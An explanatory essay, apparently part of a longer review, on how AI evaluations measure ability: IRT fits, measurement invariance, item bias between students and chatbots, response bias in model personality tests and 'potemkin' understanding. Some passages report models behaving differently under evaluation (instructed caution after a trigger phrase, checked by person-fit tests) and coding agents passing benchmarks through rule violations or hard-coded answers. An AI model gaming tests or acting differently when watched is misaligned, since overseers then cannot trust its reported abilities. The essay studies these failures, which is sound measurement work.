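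### What a single number hides

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula of Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. The differences between actual and predicted scores show where one number per model was not enough. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text with images.

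They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation. One was close to general capability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

A single capability score can hide specialisation completely. Suppose one system has an ability of 2 in coding and 0 in vision, while another has 0 in coding and 2 in vision. On a coding test and a vision test, both with difficulty 1 and slope 1, each system scores 73% in its strong area and 27% in the other. The formula gives both systems a capability of 1 and predicts that each will score 50% on both tests, which is wrong by 23 points in all four cases.

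The choice of tests then decides which system scores highest. Adding a second coding test would put the coding specialist ahead. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting any benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Averages within a benchmark have the same problem. In *Position*, a 2026 paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues count 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. A plain average therefore gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

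Safety tests fit a single number even less well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items to 192 language models. They scored an answer as right if it showed the behaviour the benchmark rewards, which for most items meant refusing a harmful request. They fitted the formula with difficulty and discrimination to each benchmark separately, so every model received eight ability scores. For the 134 models with complete scores, they used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many measurements.

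One factor explained 47% of the variation in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and it gives a model a higher score for answering them. Models that did well on HarmBench usually did well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) but badly on OR-Bench-Hard (whose correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77). An average over the four tests in the first row would therefore reward indiscriminate refusal. A model that refused ten percentage points more often on all four would gain ten points on three and lose ten on one, so its average would rise by five points.

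The finding that one factor is too few is more certain than the factors' names or even their number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not cleanly decide between two factors and three, and they describe the names as summaries of which tests go together. That caution matters because Do-Not-Answer was built to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but its results grouped with those of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

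Systems with matching abilities can give very different answers. A 40-item test could distinguish the two models on at least one benchmark in all but 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of the 134 models. The models in those 41 pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, though some of this disagreement is noise, since a model doesn't always repeat its own answers.

A model's answers can also show that the formula fits it badly. If a model fails easy items and passes hard ones, its answers are improbable at any ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation and checked whether this produced improbable patterns. When the extra caution applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase, the check caught at least 80% of runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. When it applied to every item, the check caught only 35% of runs,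 because a uniform change looks just like a higher ability.

### Whether an item measures the same thing in every system

A shared scale is useful only if the questions relate to ability in the same way for every model. Ho and colleagues couldn't check this for individual questions because many developers publish only average scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that, for this reason, developers should publish each model's answer to every question, and presents a public collection of 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

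Test theorists call the required condition measurement invariance. A test has it if, among test-takers with the same level of the construct, the distribution of answers doesn't depend on which group they belong to. In symbols, with X for the answers, ξ for the construct and g for the group,

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Under invariance, groups may differ in how much of the construct they have, but the same amount of it does not lead to different answers in different groups.

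Sühr and colleagues explain how researchers test the condition for questionnaires. They describe the answer to item i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + noise,

where the intercept α_i is the answer expected when the construct is zero and the loading λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the construct. Suppose that an item about worrying has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8 in people. A person with an anxiety of 2.5 then answers 3 on average. If the intercept in language models were 1.5, a model with the same anxiety would answer 3.5 and look more anxious than the person. Comparisons among models would still work, because all of their answers would be too high by the same amount. A loading of zero in models would be worse, since their answers would then reveal nothing about anxiety.

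Strong invariance requires equal intercepts and loadings. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only equal loadings. Sühr and colleagues conclude that when invariance does not hold between people and language models, either the test is flawed or the construct works differently in the models or is absent from them.

Differential item functioning is the same problem in a single item. It occurs when test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting the item right. A mathematics question in complicated English, for example, may be harder for students still learning the language than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

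### Students and chatbots of equal ability

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for such items in a 22-question school chemistry test and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They had answers from 931 students for the chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people for the exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each took each test 20 times, for a total of 120 runs per test.

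To compare students with chatbots of the same ability, the researchers measured ability by the rest score, which is the number of right answers on all the other items. They removed people whose scores lay outside the chatbots' range. For each item they then fitted the formula

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ · R + β₂ · G + β₃ · R · G,

where R is the rest score and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the group makes no difference once the rest score is taken into account. If only β₂ differs from zero, one group has the same advantage in log-odds at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero as well, the advantage depends on ability. The researchers flagged an item if either group term was statistically significant and the two together improved the fit by more than a set amount.

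This method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 exam questions. In chemistry, the students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%, so the differences on individual questions were hard to see from the overall scores.

| Chemistry question | Students right | Chatbot runs right | At equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 48% | 98% | easier for chatbots |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | easier for chatbots |
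| 11 | 74% | 51% | not flagged |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | harder for chatbots |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | harder for chatbots |

Question 11 shows that a large difference in raw scores is not enough for a flag.

The researchers ran a placebo check to see how often the method finds differences that aren't there. They replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people and repeated the analysis 50 times. The method never flagged an exam question. Most chemistry questions were stable too, but it flagged questions 5, 9 and 10 in more than 10% of runs. Success on those three was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test, with correlations of 0.11 or less. The researchers therefore recommend using the method only for questions with a correlation of at least 0.20. An older method, which sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups within each band, flagged 17 chemistry questions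 and 29 exam questions, and did much worse on the placebo check.

Twenty runs of one chatbot are much more alike than twenty students, so the 120 runs carry less information than 120 independent test-takers would. The placebo check can't detect this weakness because its groups consisted of separate people. The flags are therefore good evidence about these six chatbots, but much weaker evidence about chatbots in general. The analysis also pools old and new versions, which differ greatly in ability.

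Two chemistry experts examined the flagged chemistry questions. They thought the chatbots did well where an answer follows from a formal rule, and avoided some traps based on common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions. They thought the chatbots did worse on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. In Question 15, for instance, students had to realise that they could use the ratio of two gas volumes because the volumes "were measured under the same conditions". These explanations are plausible, but the experts knew in advance which questions favoured the chatbots and didn't check unflagged questions for the same features.

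### The circularity in matching on ability

The rest score for question 22 comes from the other 21 questions, nine of which the method also flagged. So even though it leaves out question 22, the score still measures ability partly with questions that may work differently in the two groups.

Take a test that is half text questions and half diagram questions, all with a difficulty of 0 for people. A chatbot gets 73% of the text questions right and 27% of the diagram questions. At least two explanations fit these scores exactly:

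| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's ability | 1 | −1 |
| Text questions, for chatbots | as hard as for people | 2 units easier |
| Diagram questions, for chatbots | 2 units harder | as hard as for people |
| Predicted score on text | σ(1 − 0) = 73% | σ(−1 + 2) = 73% |
| Predicted score on diagrams | σ(1 − 2) = 27% | σ(−1 − 0) = 27% |

The chatbot may be able but struggle with diagrams (explanation A), or it may be weak but happen to find text questions easy (explanation B). More questions of the same two kinds wouldn't show which is right, because both explanations make the same prediction for every question. The cause is again the missing zero point, since adding the same constant to the chatbot's ability and to the difficulty of every question for chatbots changes no predictions. The answers determine only how the questions differ from one another in difficulty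 for chatbots.

Matching on the rest score assumes that the other questions are fair on average. This gives an explanation in between, in which the diagram questions look harder for chatbots and the text questions look easier. Some questions in the chemistry test could therefore have been flagged as easier for chatbots only because other questions are harder for them, or the reverse.

Test developers often remove flagged items, match again on the rest and repeat until the flags stop changing. This works well if only a few items are unfair. If most of them favour the same group by a similar amount, the unfair majority becomes the baseline and the method flags the fair items.

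Choosing particular items as anchors still requires assuming that those items work alike across groups. Dhar and colleagues studied whether questions keep their difficulty when translated. They gave two translated benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (general knowledge in seven), to about 100 language models each. As anchors they used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. These items keep their places relative to one another, but if all of them became harder in Swahili by the same amount, the change would look like weaker Swahili in the models.

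To break the circle, an examiner needs evidence from outside the table of answers, such as a reason to think that certain items require the same skill from both groups, or another task on which explanations A and B predict different results.

### Questionnaires with reversed questions

Personality questionnaires contain some outside evidence of this kind, because an item's wording shows which way a trait should affect the answer. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Psychologists call the first item forward-keyed and the second reverse-keyed. Someone who likes to agree will agree with both.

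Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate traits from habits of answering. On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. If θ is a respondent's trait and b is a bias towards high or low numbers, then the average answers should be

forward items: θ + b
reversed items: 6 − θ + b.

The trait score is 3 plus half the difference between the forward and reversed averages, and the bias is half their sum, minus 3. A person who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

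The correlation between respondents' forward and reversed averages is negative if they differ mostly in the trait, because those with high forward averages have low reversed averages, and positive if they differ mostly in bias. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. For the five traits it measures, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. By their formula, (1 + correlation) / 2, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models.

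Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without these models, the correlations were somewhat lower but still positive, from +0.55 to +0.74. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the result either, because leaving out reversed items that contained a negation hardly changed it.

Meyer and colleagues then extended the analysis to 29 instruments, including risk-taking scales and tasks in which the respondent chooses between lotteries. The lottery equivalent of reversing an item is to make the risky choice option A in some problems and option B in others. A model that prefers option B regardless of content will look cautious in some problems and daring in others.

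When nearly all of an instrument's items pointed in the same direction, the average correlation between the models' answers to them was 0.61, which researchers would normally take as a sign that the items measure one trait. When about half the items were reversed, the correlation fell to nearly zero. Across the instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 in people.

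So measurement invariance between people and these models fails badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Dorner and colleagues. The three language models in that study tended to agree with both items and their opposites, and their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in people, even where the usual measure of reliability looked good. Meyer and colleagues found that some models preferred high numbers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree is unlikely to explain their results.

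These findings also weaken claims that a model has a "human-like" personality because its average scores are close to those of people. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 5 to everything averages 3, because a 5 on a reversed item counts as a 1. That is within the range of human averages, 2.89 to 3.66, in a reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite.

The evidence is thinner for the most capable models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The other ten included Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models. On a common scale for the instruments with both kinds of item, their bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. Ten models are too few for a reliable correlation. The results don't prove that models lack stable dispositions. Many items, such as one about enjoying parties, make little sense for a language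 model, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether a questionnaire designed for models would do better.

### How much invariance a comparison needs

One can reasonably object that this condition is too strict, since hardly any real test would meet it for every item. Differences in single items also have little effect on a total. The 42-point difference on chemistry question 22 changes the average over 22 questions by about two points, and items that favour opposite groups partly cancel out.

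Dhar and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. When translated from English, 48% of the MGSM items they tested and 32% of the Global MMLU items changed significantly in difficulty, but the models' rankings stayed largely the same. The researchers used the Rasch model to choose the more informative half of the items in one language, then ranked the models on those items in another language. The median correlation between this ranking and the ranking on the full test was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full test includes the selected items.

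In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) require their test of cultural values to rank models in a stable order. The test offers two defensible courses of action in each situation, and the score is how often a model chooses the one that counts towards a given value. The researchers tested 20 models, varying the role and the topic, and also tested 11 of them with a Russian translation and a second setting for the randomness of their answers. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale across these conditions, but the order of the models remained much the same. An examiner could then say that one model leans further towards a value than another, even without a meaningful figure for either.

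Stable rankings across translations are enough for many purposes, but they are less reassuring than they seem. The same models answer in both languages, so a clumsy translation that makes a question harder for all of them leaves their order unchanged. A question that is harder for one system than for another of equal ability affects the order directly. If 10 of 40 questions put one of two equally able systems at a disadvantage of 40 percentage points, its overall score will be 10 percentage points lower every time they take the test.

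A ranking can also be stable because of response bias rather than the trait being measured. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias was fairly constant in direction and size, especially within one questionnaire. On a questionnaire without reversed items, a model that tends to choose high numbers would rank near the top each time, whether or not it had the trait.

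## Systems that pass the same test and differ on the next

Scores, rankings and shared errors describe how systems did on one set of questions, but people usually want to know how the systems will do on others. Two experiments measured what happened when the questions changed, the first with an early language model and the second with chat models from 2024 and early 2025.

### One hundred copies of one model

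In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the same task. The copies started from the same BERT weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

The task was natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training examples and the 9,815 new examples in the first test all came from a collection called MNLI.

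On that test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526, and pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Two copies that give the same label are either both right or both wrong, so the error consistency between copies must have averaged at least 0.74, slightly more than the 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S.

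The second test, HANS, contains sentences on which simple shortcuts fail. One is lexical overlap, the assumption that a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. This works for the MNLI example "Finally she turned back to him", which implies "She turned to him", but fails when the hypothesis gives those words different roles.

| Change | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
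|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
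| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

HANS treats "contradiction" and "neutral" as one answer, so guessing would score 50%. Most of the averages are well below that because the copies tended to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlapped. On matching sentences where "entailment" was correct, they averaged 96%.

Even the best copies had not mastered grammar. The copy that scored 66.2% on swapped sentences scored at most 4% on passives, so an examiner who used swapped sentences to find a copy that tracks who did what to whom would have chosen one that almost always gets passives wrong.

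McCoy and colleagues think many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and small chance differences in training determine which one a copy reaches. The MNLI test can't distinguish these solutions because its examples come from the same source as the training data. The variation is not inevitable. In an earlier experiment they describe, six types of network each learned an ambiguous artificial task 100 times, and some types generalised the same way every time while others varied between runs. They suggest that stronger built-in preferences, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence, would reduce the variation.

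### How many training runs a comparison needs

BERT is far weaker than current models, so its failures on these sentences are mainly of historical interest. Variation between training runs is still a practical problem. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, asked how many runs it takes to show that two training methods perform equally well. If each run has its own sample of test items, the variance of its score has two parts:

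variance = σ² + v,

where σ² comes from differences between training runs and v from the limited number of items. A longer test reduces only v. Suppose that runs of one method differ by a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points and are right on 84% of items. With 1,000 items, the score of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With 100,000 items it is still 0.8 points.

In Knopov and Shvai's main case, two methods for training image models had AUROC scores within 0.006 of each other after two runs each. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of another. Knopov and Shvai wanted to show that the true difference between the methods was less than 0.01. They calculated that two runs per method would show this about 3% of the time, and that an 80% chance of showing it would take about 12 runs per method even if the methods were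 exactly equal.

The variance between training runs, σ², matters for claims about a training method. An examiner comparing two finished systems can ignore it because those systems won't be retrained. In both cases, though, the result applies only to the kind of item on the test. Knopov and Shvai point out that neither more runs nor more items from the same source show how the difference would change on another benchmark. McCoy and colleagues had 100 runs and nearly 10,000 examples, and the MNLI results still did not indicate how widely scores would range on HANS.

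### Why a short exam can work for people

A few exam questions usually show whether a student knows what a haiku is, even though they can't cover every poem. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the limited number of ways people misunderstand a concept. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every example. The paper makes this idea precise with three definitions.

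- An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people can have.
- A keystone set is a minimal set of texts such that any f in F that agrees with f* on the set is f* itself.
- A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on a keystone set but differs from f* elsewhere. Each text that it marks wrongly is a potemkin, after the fake villages of the same name.

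Suppose a haiku is any poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people misunderstand this in only three ways. On an exam, people judge whether each of three poems is a haiku. The last column shows a poem that is not on the exam.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about taxes | 6-6-5, about a frog | 5-7-5-7-7, about a frog | Not on the exam: 5-7-5, about a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no | yes |
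| Person: must also be about nature | **no** | no | no | **no** |
| Person: any three lines with 17 syllables in total | yes | **yes** | no | yes |
| Person: any poem that opens with 5-7-5 | yes | no | **yes** | yes |
| Machine: 5-7-5, but counts "bicycle" as two syllables | yes | no | no | **no** |

Bold type marks the mistakes. Each exam question detects exactly one human misunderstanding, so a person who answers all three correctly must have the correct interpretation. The machine also answers all three correctly, but it is wrong about the bicycle poem. Adding that poem to the exam would detect this machine's mistake but not that of a machine that miscounts "umbrella". If a machine could be wrong about any poem independently of the others, only an exam that included every poem would be safe.

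Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid for language models if models can have the same interpretations as people. It would be enough if people could have every misunderstanding that a model can have. Unlike differential item functioning, which concerns the questions on a test, this condition concerns all the questions the test leaves out.

The BERT copies fit the same description. A person who scored 84% on MNLI would be unlikely to think that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", so the score would be good evidence that the person understands simple sentences. In both cases, inferring a wider ability from a passed test requires an assumption about what mistakes the test-taker might make. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the example of the bar exam, which predicts competence in law graduates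 because what they need to pass it carries over to the job. This argument doesn't depend on whether language models understand anything, a question on which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone, on the assumption that a person who can define a haiku clearly knows what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. They then had to use the concepts in three tasks:

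- classifying examples as genuine or not;
- generating an example that also met some extra constraints;
- editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification only, to make 1 stand for chance. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples.

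In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers.

Failure rates varied widely between subjects. In the generating task, the seven models failed on an average of 71% of the game theory concepts but only 16% of the psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no failures on the biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on every game theory concept. The constraints on the games may explain part of the difference. A request could specify payoffs and require every number in the table to be different, so a model could fail by losing track of the numbers even if it knew what a Nash equilibrium was.

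Such failures can be misleading. In a later experiment, described in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), the last three sentences of a passage had to mirror the first three. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out the structure, counted and revised, but was off by one word in two of the three pairs and scored 0.33. A Llama model copied its first three sentences in reverse order, without explicit reasoning, and scored 1.0.

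### Models that reject their own answers

A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (reported as 0.22, after doubling). The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

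They then extended this into an automated procedure that works for any subject.

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Have the model write five new questions about the same concept and answer them.
3. Have it write another version of each answer with a subtle mistake.
4. In separate queries, have it grade the answers. Count a failure whenever it rejects an answer that it meant to be right or accepts one that it meant to be wrong.

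In one example, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When it graded that answer, it rejected it.

The average failure rate was 31%, which Mancoridis and colleagues doubled to 0.62 and called a lower bound on potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, but if it accepts its own wrong answer, the procedure counts no failure. This reasoning supports a lower bound of 31%, not 62%, on the share of cases with a mistake. Counting these mistakes as potemkins also assumes that each one is a misunderstanding of the concept. The grader had instructions to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so a small slip in an explanation could count as a potemkin.

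The two procedures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often about examples, but had two of the three lowest failure rates in the automated procedure. o3-mini had the lowest rate of contradiction (0.03) but a higher failure rate than either of them (0.66). Neither figure can therefore serve as a general measure of how well a model grasps concepts.

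### Objections and newer models

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. It also criticises the lack of a human baseline and argues that the doubling makes the figures look larger and harder to interpret. The last complaint is fair, but the post's table overcorrects by also halving the rates for generating and editing, to 20% each. Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate.

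Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first objection in advance. They enlarged the keystone set by also requiring several correct classifications, which improved the models' success on further examples only modestly. They also respond to the worry that people might fail the tasks too, giving examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But examples they selected themselves don't show how often people would fail. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that psychologists treat producing and understanding language as related but separate abilities in people, so people probably also have some gap between defining a concept and using it.

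If people who can define these concepts also misclassified a quarter of the examples, a correct definition would not be good evidence of understanding in people either, and the contrast with machines would mostly disappear. It would still be true that these models can define a concept correctly and then fail to use it correctly.

The post also mocks the source of the psychological examples, which were 40 posts from a Reddit forum. Three psychologists judged each post for each bias, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the majority view. But ambiguous posts can't explain the whole result, because the models also misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples, which economics PhD students wrote.

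The rates from 2025 shouldn't be applied to current models, but related problems persist. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reused the idea of self-checking, but not the original benchmark, to test whether ten models agreed with their own output across 491 concepts and 3,951 cases. Agreement varied systematically between models and between types of test. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 model listed attributes of the six-yard line, then denied that the line had all of them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports that even leading models may judge their own most likely answers to be wrong. It also shows that training can narrow this gap between generating and judging answers, which suggests the gap is not a fixed property of language models.

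A model may also reject its own answer because it tends to reject answers in general. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were better at spotting false definitions than at accepting true ones. The researchers had expected the models to recognise the true definitions and miss the subtle changes. Most models looked for faults or even invented them, though Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and accepted the definition anyway.

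The size of this effect is uncertain, because the printed prompt has a place for the definition but not for the term. A model that didn't know which term it was judging would have good reason to find a definition incomplete. Still, a habit of rejecting answers would raise the failure rate in the automated procedure, and that habit would be weak evidence about whether the model understands second cousins.

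### Tests that separate strategies

Cherep, Singh and Maes, in the 2026 paper *Position*, propose designing tests to tell apart agents that have the same score. They compare such agents to two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Let M be an agent's score and φ the property of interest, such as its strategy. A behavioural test adds a measure B, drawn from the record of what the agent did, such that for two agents π₁ and π₂

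φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) implies B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂), even if M(π₁) = M(π₂).

Two programming agents may both pass every automatic check on a bug fix, although one has found the cause and the other has hard-coded answers for the cases the checks cover. The sequence of their actions, including the size and structure of their edits, can show the difference.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 tasks in a comparison based on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test. An audit of their methods classed 2 of GPT-5.1 Codex's passes as rule violations and 29 as unearned but "neutral", leaving 73 earned passes. It classed 71 of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes as rule violations and 2 as unearned but neutral, leaving 31. GPT-6 Astra passed only 96 tasks, but 92 of its passes were earned.

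Changing the environment can reveal differences between agents that perform equally well on a test. A shopping agent that always picks the highest-rated product may please a customer as often as one that works out what the customer wants. If an examiner alters only the ratings, the first agent will change its choices more. Cherep and colleagues built a system that intercepts web pages to make such changes, and found that shopping agents were much more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges. They also cite an experiment with walking robots in which a simple controller that ignored its sensors did about as well as trained ones. Adding noise to the sensors made the trained controllers perform much worse, while the simple one kept working.

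HANS is a test of this kind for language, and it is much more informative than MNLI about whether a system uses grammar or relies on word overlap. Suppose a system that uses grammar is right on 95% of swapped sentences and one that relies on word overlap is right on 5%. A single correct answer then multiplies the odds that the system uses grammar by 95/5 = 19. If both kinds of system are right on 84% of MNLI examples, each correct answer there multiplies the odds by 84/84 = 1, so even ten thousand correct answers would not change them.

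But this calculation allows for only two strategies. A BERT copy that scored 66.2% on swapped sentences and almost nothing on passives fits neither. The condition on B is equally demanding, because it must hold for every pair of agents that differ in φ, not just the two the examiner had in mind. The proofs of non-identifiability show that no finite record can meet this condition for all conceivable agents if φ includes behaviour in situations outside the test.

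Such tests therefore weaken the assumption an examiner has to make about how a system can go wrong, but don't remove it. An examiner who uses only MNLI has to assume that the system uses no shortcut that works on MNLI, while adding HANS reduces this to assuming that it uses none that works on both. Each new test helps most when somebody has already thought of the shortcut it excludes, such as ignoring word order. Hardly anyone would guess that a model miscounts the syllables in "bicycle".

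Examining a system's internals could suggest shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for. Cherep and colleagues mainly describe the opposite order, in which researchers find a pattern through behavioural tests and then look inside the system for its cause. They regard the two approaches as complementary, since it is hard to predict from findings about internal mechanisms what an agent will do in a new environment.

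## Using shared inputs to compare internal representations

When two networks process the same photographs in the same order, a given row of their activation tables represents the same photograph in both, although the columns don't correspond. Most methods for comparing internal representations therefore describe each row by its relation to other rows, which doesn't require knowing what any column refers to.

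### Describing an input by its similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, used this idea to build a common coordinate system. They chose some inputs as anchors and replaced the activations x of every input with their cosine similarities to the anchors' activations a₁, …, aₘ:

r(x) = ( cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ) ).

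With 300 anchors, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 would each represent a photograph with 300 numbers, instead of 2,048 and 1,280 respectively. In both lists, the fifth number would be the photograph's similarity to the fifth anchor, so an examiner could compare them entry by entry.

In a simple example, a network has two neurons, and the anchors are a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a car. The new photograph shows a cat in a car.

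| Network | Cat anchor | Car anchor | New photograph | Its similarities to the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Copy rotated by a quarter turn | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Copy with the first number tripled | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.8, 0.8) | (0.91, 0.41) |

The rotation changes all the activations but not the similarities. Tripling one number changes the similarities enough that the photograph is now more similar to the cat anchor than to the car anchor. But a later layer could undo the tripling, as in the stretched linear network.

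The anchors also have to cover the space. With only the cat anchor, photographs at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) would both have the description 0.6, although they point in very different directions.

Moschella and colleagues assumed that retraining a network mostly rotates, reflects or rescales its representations, all of which preserve angles. One of their tests used FastText and Word2Vec, two older systems that assign a list of numbers to every word. For about 20,000 English words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two lists was 0.01. After the researchers described each word by its similarity to 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the average rose to 0.86. The two systems still differed in many details, sharing only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours.

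Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, dealt with the uneven stretching. They replaced the cosine with

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (a − μ),

where μ is the network's average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction. Suppose that the activations in the example average zero and that, in the original network, the two numbers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Tripling the first number raises its variance to 9. In the tripled copy, the new photograph's similarity to the cat anchor is then 1.8 · 3 / 9 = 0.6, and its similarity to the car anchor is 0.8 · 1 / 1 = 0.8, just as in the original.

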